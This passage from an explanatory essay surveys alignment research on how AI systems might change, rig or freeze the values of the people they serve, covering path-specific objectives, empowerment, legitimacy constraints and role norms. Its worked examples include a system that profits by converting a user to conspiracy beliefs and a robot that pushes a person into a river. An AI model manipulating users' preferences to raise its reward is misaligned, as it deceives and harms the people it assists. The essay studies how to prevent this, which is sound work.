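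A summary of the project from the University of Bristol compares the task to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. The comparison supports averaging but helps less with choosing the weights. People can eventually measure the sea level and give more weight to the scientists who were more accurate, but no such measurement will show that Ana abroad was more accurate than Ana at home.

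The book also considers Parfit's defence of discounting the future, on which people may care less about later selves who are less closely connected to them. A designer who followed this would give less weight to selves whom the machine had changed a great deal. That could protect Bob, but only if the discount were steep. The system would leave him alone over ten steps only if a point for converted Bob counted for less than two ninths of a point for ordinary Bob, and over a hundred steps only if it counted for less than one ninth. The same discount would also count against an education that changed someone deeply for the better.

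Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. If Ana reconsiders the weights at every step, she may begin a plan that a later Ana abandons. And her scores today may already reflect how much she cares about the person she will become, so averaging could count that concern twice. They still consider Pettigrew's framework a significant advance. It requires the designer to state how much each self counts, whereas the real-time objective leaves the same decision implicit in a sum.

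### What remains when the machine is uncertain

Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every possible θ and how each action would affect θ. Even then, ordinary and converted Bob disagree, so the machine's ignorance does not cause the dispute. Designers can drop this assumption and let the machine have credences about what θ will be at each step under each policy. These credences are ordinary forecasts, which the machine can improve with evidence.

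Suppose the system isn't sure whether Bob can be converted. It has ten steps, and can tell after one exposure whether the attempt has worked. If the attempt has worked, the system continues, and the real-time total is 800. If not, the system stops, and the total is −100 + 9 × 10 = −10. Leaving him alone from the start gives a total of 100. If the system's credence that he can be converted is *p*, the expected total from an attempt is 800*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 100 when *p* is above about 14 per cent. If the system instead scores every step by ordinary Bob's preferences, the attempt isn't worthwhile at any value of *p*.

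A system with a credence of 0.5 would therefore try to convert Bob under one rule and leave him alone under the other. Better evidence about how suggestible he is would improve its forecast under both rules but wouldn't help it choose between them. It could ask Bob which of his selves should count, but he may well answer differently before and after conversion, and the system can influence whether he has been converted when it asks.

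## Designs that protect how values are formed

Asking Bob does not settle which of his selves should count, so some researchers try to avoid choosing between those selves and instead set conditions on how a machine may take part in forming them. Teachers already work under similar conditions. A teacher may not know what her pupils will come to care about, but she knows not to lie to them or mark them down for disagreeing with her.

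### Taking the reward out of influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify what they want for it and a machine could easily do harm by deliberately acting on it. One example is a person's political beliefs. They propose keeping the machine's goal but changing which effects of an action count towards it. For a recommender system, a path-specific objective counts clicks the system gets by finding articles that suit the user's existing tastes, but not clicks it gets by changing those tastes.

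Let *Z* be the delicate state, such as the user's preferences. An ordinary machine scores an action *a* by U(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *Z*ₐ is what *Z* becomes after that action. A machine with a path-specific objective scores it by U(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ is what *Z* would have become after some default action. Since *Z*₀ is the same whatever the machine does, the machine cannot raise an action's score by changing the user's preferences.

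Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A robot with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person would still be on the path after a push, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It also has no reason to help them out of the river, because the objective removes any reward for changing the delicate state, for better or worse.

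The machine must estimate how preferences would have developed under the default, but it doesn't need to know which preferences are good. Experiments alone cannot establish how preferences would have developed beyond a single step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how preferences drift, or freezing preferences at their present value. They treat the counterfactual remedy for rigging as a special case of their method.

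They tested the path-specific objective in a simulation with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Every so often, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours systems that make their users predictable. All three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

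The method therefore removes a motive for influence but may leave much of the influence in place. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this way because people already face pressure from many directions. Ana's priorities look less stable, since she might come to agree with a careless mistake in her assistant's record of them.

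### Keeping options open

Another approach doesn't estimate what the person wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) train a machine to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much her actions affect what happens later. They measure this by mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If she is equally likely to open either of two doors that lead to different rooms, her choice carries one bit of information about where she will end up. With four equally likely doors and four rooms, it carries two bits. If every door leads to the same room, it carries none. Maximising this quantity gives the machine an incentive to clear obstacles out of her way. To do so, it needs only to observe what she does and learn what tends to follow.

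The researchers tried the method in three kitchens from the video game Overcooked and compared it with a helper that inferred the person's rewards, one that used an earlier measure of empowerment, and one that acted at random. The table gives the average reward.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring rewards | Earlier empowerment method | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
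| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the random helper did much better than the one that tried to infer what its partner wanted, so poor inference can be worse than none. This is encouraging for a method that skips inference. But the partners were programs trained to imitate human players, and a cook in Overcooked has a clear goal, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would help someone who has yet to form a goal.

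Myers and colleagues also prove that, if the machine looks far enough ahead, the square root of empowerment is at most β/*e* times the average reward the person achieves, where β measures how reliably she picks what serves her goals. More empowerment therefore raises the minimum for that average. But the average is taken over people whose goals are spread evenly across every possible state of the world, so the bound need not hold for someone with one particular goal.

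The obvious objection is that people often want to give up options. A couple with a child can no longer take many of the holidays they used to, but Myers and colleagues say an assistant should not discourage a couple from having a child. Kanwal and Tran suggest relying on empowerment only while the person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict. That protects a couple who have firmly decided, provided the machine can recognise a firm decision.

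The formula creates a further problem for someone who is making up her mind. Myers and colleagues calculate empowerment from what a person tends to do, whereas most earlier work used the maximum control she could have. Suppose Ana is equally likely to accept or decline the post, and each answer leads to a different life. Her answer then carries one bit of information. If the assistant pressed her until she was 90 per cent likely to accept, her answer would carry only 0.47 bits, so the new measure discourages pressure. But the figure would fall by the same amount if she became 90 per cent likely to accept by thinking the matter over herself. The earlier measure stays at one bit in both cases, so it neither penalises her for reaching a decision nor protects her from being pushed into one.

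### Ana's decision under two designs

The two designs can give Ana different advice. Suppose that without any influence from her assistant, she would give family and career equal weight. The first column of numbers in the table below uses the earlier scores for her four options. The second contains invented figures for how many different lives would still be open to her a year later. Splitting the year leaves only one life open because both employers want a long contract. The post leaves more because it would give her contacts at two other laboratories.

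| Option | Worth at equal weights | Lives open to her in a year | Bits, if she is equally likely to choose each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the post | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stay | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Split the year | 5.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Sales job | 4.0 | 2 | 1 |

An assistant scored by whatever Ana came to prefer could do well by persuading her to care only about her career, because the post would then be worth 9. With a path-specific objective, the assistant calculates as if its arguments left her weights unchanged. On that calculation, she would split the year, for a score of 5.75, whether or not it tried to persuade her. It gains nothing from persuasion, so it helps her arrange the split.

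The empowering assistant favours the post, which leaves Ana four lives to choose from. It would give the same advice if she put a weight of 0.9 on family, although staying would then be worth 7.5 to her and the post only 2.7. Because it doesn't estimate her weights, it avoids getting them wrong but can't adapt its advice to them. Its advice also depends on how the designer counts lives. If two nearby laboratories offered much the same work, the designer might reasonably count them as one option, but would need some idea of what matters to Ana to decide whether to do so.

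Ana asked how much living near her parents should matter compared with her work, and neither assistant has much reason to help her answer that. The first gets no credit for any new view she reaches by thinking about it. The second gains if the employer will hold the offer open for six months, but it gains the same however she spends them. A friend who wanted to help would be willing to change her mind by some means but not others.

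### Legitimate changes of value

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, makes that distinction central to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), which argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out simply preserving people's current values. An assistant could wrong Ana by keeping her as she is, for instance by filling every evening with reminders of the life she already has.

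Ammann suggests testing how far the person determines the change herself. To apply this test, the assistant would need to estimate how a change is coming about, such as whether Ana knows what the assistant is trying to do and could easily disagree with it. It would not need to know what values she will end up with. Ammann offers this as an argument about what alignment requires, and no one has yet turned it into an algorithm or tested it in an experiment.

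The size of a change is a poor guide to its legitimacy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Most people would approve of such a change if the system used accurate evidence, but would object if it made the evidence up, even if beliefs changed by the same amount.

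Kanwal and Tran turn ideas of this kind into mathematical constraints, in a programme they call Constructive Alignment. The machine tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy limits on how it changes her:

- **Inner coherence:** conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a set level.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back from the preferences she has at the end, she must not be dissatisfied with the course of events by more than a set amount.
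- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must stay within a set distance of what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the machine must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the machine is of her preferences, the more weight it must give to keeping her options open.

These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores were identical. Once converted, Bob endorses his conversion, so reflective endorsement would allow it, but epistemic integrity would rule it out if the theories are false. Epistemic integrity would allow a nudge for Diana to go for a run, because the nudge gives her no false beliefs. Someone still has to decide what counts as a factual error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

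Bounded influence is the most precise of the five and shows how much depends on the details. If π is the machine's policy and π₀ the baseline, the constraint is

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between the two sets of expected preferences at time *t*, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to the distance at each step. Suppose a good conversation raises the weight Ana gives to family from 0.5 to 0.6, and it stays there, while under the baseline it would have remained at 0.5. The gap is 0.1 every month, so a budget of 1 runs out after ten months although she changed her mind only once. Any lasting change eventually exhausts a fixed budget. Designers could count only new changes instead, but they would also have to stop a machine that moved people a long way, waited, and used the next period's allowance to move them further.

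Designers must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, since a good tutor changes pupils a lot. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or prejudice. They also describe their five constraints as one possible set that reflects normative choices.

The machine also cannot directly observe the well-being it is supposed to improve. Kanwal and Tran write this as R\*, the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole course of events, which the machine must estimate from what she does and says. Their framework keeps this hidden target and adds limits on how the machine may pursue it. They presented the framework as a starting point at a workshop in January 2026, without experiments. It leaves others to choose the tolerances and distance measures.

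### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have simulated the other danger Ammann describes, in which a machine prevents people from changing. In their model, each of 1,000 people has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls her values back towards that average. Meanwhile, the values that would serve her best in her society slowly drift. She follows them by learning from experience, with some influence from her neighbours.

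For a single user and a steady drift, they show that her values lag behind by

(α + λ) / (λ*w*) steps' worth of drift,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how quickly she learns from experience. With their default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, she is 40 steps behind. Without an assistant she would be 20 steps behind. If the assistant replaced its picture of her completely at every step, the lag would be 22, so most of the damage comes from the out-of-date picture. Users do not necessarily notice the problem. They trust an assistant whose picture matches them, and continue to trust it when both have fallen behind together.

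As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, which weakens the assistant's pull on a user's values when they have fallen far behind current conditions and lets it recover once they have caught up. In their simulation, this frees people who would otherwise have been stuck with outdated values after a sudden change. However, to judge how far behind a user is, the assistant needs to know which values suit the new conditions. The simulation supplies those values as an input, but a real assistant would have to rely on some proxy.

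The model also assumes that people do well to follow every change in social norms. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a pull towards the past could be useful if a society were abandoning its protections for human rights. The simulated assistants also don't plan, and updating quickly looks safe in the model partly because no assistant considers what it could gain by changing its user. The results give a reason to worry about assistants with long memories, but they involve no data from real users.

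### Norms for a role

A careers adviser can help Ana without a theory of how she should rank her family against her work. The adviser's role has norms, such as declaring any commission from the laboratory and answering the question Ana asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms like these instead of anyone's preferences. A system with a narrow job would meet the standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in how such systems behave would negotiate the standards.

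The assistant would then be uncertain about what its role requires in a particular case, which is often easier to find out than what Ana will come to value. Existing training data may help with this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers confuse overall preferences with judgements about whether something meets a particular norm. Someone who rates two chatbot answers is mostly judging which is the better answer of its kind. The rating therefore gives some evidence about the role but little about how the rater wants to live. The proposal as a whole is still a research programme.

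*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the institutions around a machine. A well-designed assistant may still belong to a company that measures success badly. In the paper's example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the company and then quarterly revenue for investors. The paper calls for AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure and connect them to the reasons people have for them. Such a model might include only considerations that are part of living well, and leave out means to an end, such as acquiring wealth. It might also require each new value to improve on an older one, for instance by correcting an omission.

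An assistant that used such a model would try to distinguish Ana's lasting values from passing wants. If she said she wanted to live healthily, it would find out whether she meant energy and enjoyment or better blood tests. Edelman and colleagues list an open question about how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think or subtly manipulating her. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main example with results is the moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues.

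Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a thick model excludes some things that people sincerely care about. If Ana wanted the post partly because the laboratory is famous, a model might classify that reason as social pressure and exclude it, even though it mattered a great deal to her. She could object, and Edelman and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and contest what a model attributes to them.

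One of Edelman and colleagues' institutional proposals could also bring back the incentive to steer people's values. They imagine intermediaries that pay AI companies according to how well customers flourish by their own values. This would be much better than paying for hours of use, but if a company could influence those values, it could earn more by making its customers easier to satisfy. Edelman and colleagues do ask for measures of flourishing that resist manipulation, and these would also have to resist manipulation of the values themselves.

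Developers already write norms for the role of assistant. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that a model nudging everyone it talks to could shift opinion across a whole society. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts.

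These rules would stop Ana's assistant from flattering her or hiding a low salary. They do less to protect her priorities, because even an assistant with no agenda has to ask some question first. Another limitation is that companies wrote these documents, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the norms. When Tomašev and colleagues added values chosen by a developer to their model, those values pulled every group towards the same point, even when people had little influence on one another. They see more promise in documents that allow different principles in different contexts. They also expect a constitution to work better when norms change if it relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, as Anthropic's does.

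### The fixed fact one level up

All these designs depend on words that carry value judgements. Someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which options are worth keeping open, which changes are legitimate and what a good assistant does. If Ana's assistant is unsure whether a question would be legitimate, there must, it seems, be a fact about legitimacy for it to be unsure about. Talking to assistants may also shape people's views on legitimacy. If the assistant pressed Ana a little harder each month, she might come to see pressure as a normal part of advice.

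Defenders of these designs can reply that people agree more about fair procedures than about good lives. People who disagree about whether Ana should go or stay can still agree that her assistant must not invent a hospital appointment for her father. Most participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues thought its result was fair even if their own value did not win, which is some evidence that people can accept a procedure even when it does not favor their values.

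Agreed rules also give a machine something definite to be uncertain about. A group of people can draw up a code for assistants this year and amend it next year. Until they amend it, there is usually a fact about whether the code allows an assistant to hide a salary figure, even if there is no fact yet about what Ana values most. The assistant can check the text and earlier rulings, or ask whoever is responsible. It is again uncertain about a fixed fact, but this fact is about what people have agreed, so it doesn't require a standard of value independent of them. Their agreement doesn't make the code good, and people who think it is bad can argue for changing it.

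This reply works best for lies, threats and concealment, and less well where honest influences lead to different results. The assistant can honestly begin with Ana's parents or with the laboratory, but its choice affects her priorities. The code could require the assistant to choose the order at random and tell her that it had. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, she would then put home first half the time. The assistant could no longer choose her priorities by choosing the order, but a coin toss would still influence them, and nothing in the code would show that one half was the right probability. In Diana's case, people disagree even about the procedure. Some would let an assistant nudge her because she will be glad of it later, and others would say that her refusal should be final.

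Revision is harder to protect than it looks, because the people who revise the rules use assistants too. Tomašev and colleagues consider what happens when institutions follow public opinion while assistants hold opinion back. Their formula for how fast social norms then move, as a share of the speed at which outside conditions alone would move them, is

1 / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)),

where κ is how closely institutions follow the public. If κ equals *w* and there are no assistants, norms move at half that speed. With assistants at the default settings, they move at a third of it. The figures depend on a very simple model, but the mechanism could apply to a code for assistants as much as to any other norm. People who had grown used to a bad rule with their assistants' help might see no need to change it. They would be in a better position to notice if some of their evidence, and some of their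 arguments about it, came from outside the systems that the rule governs.
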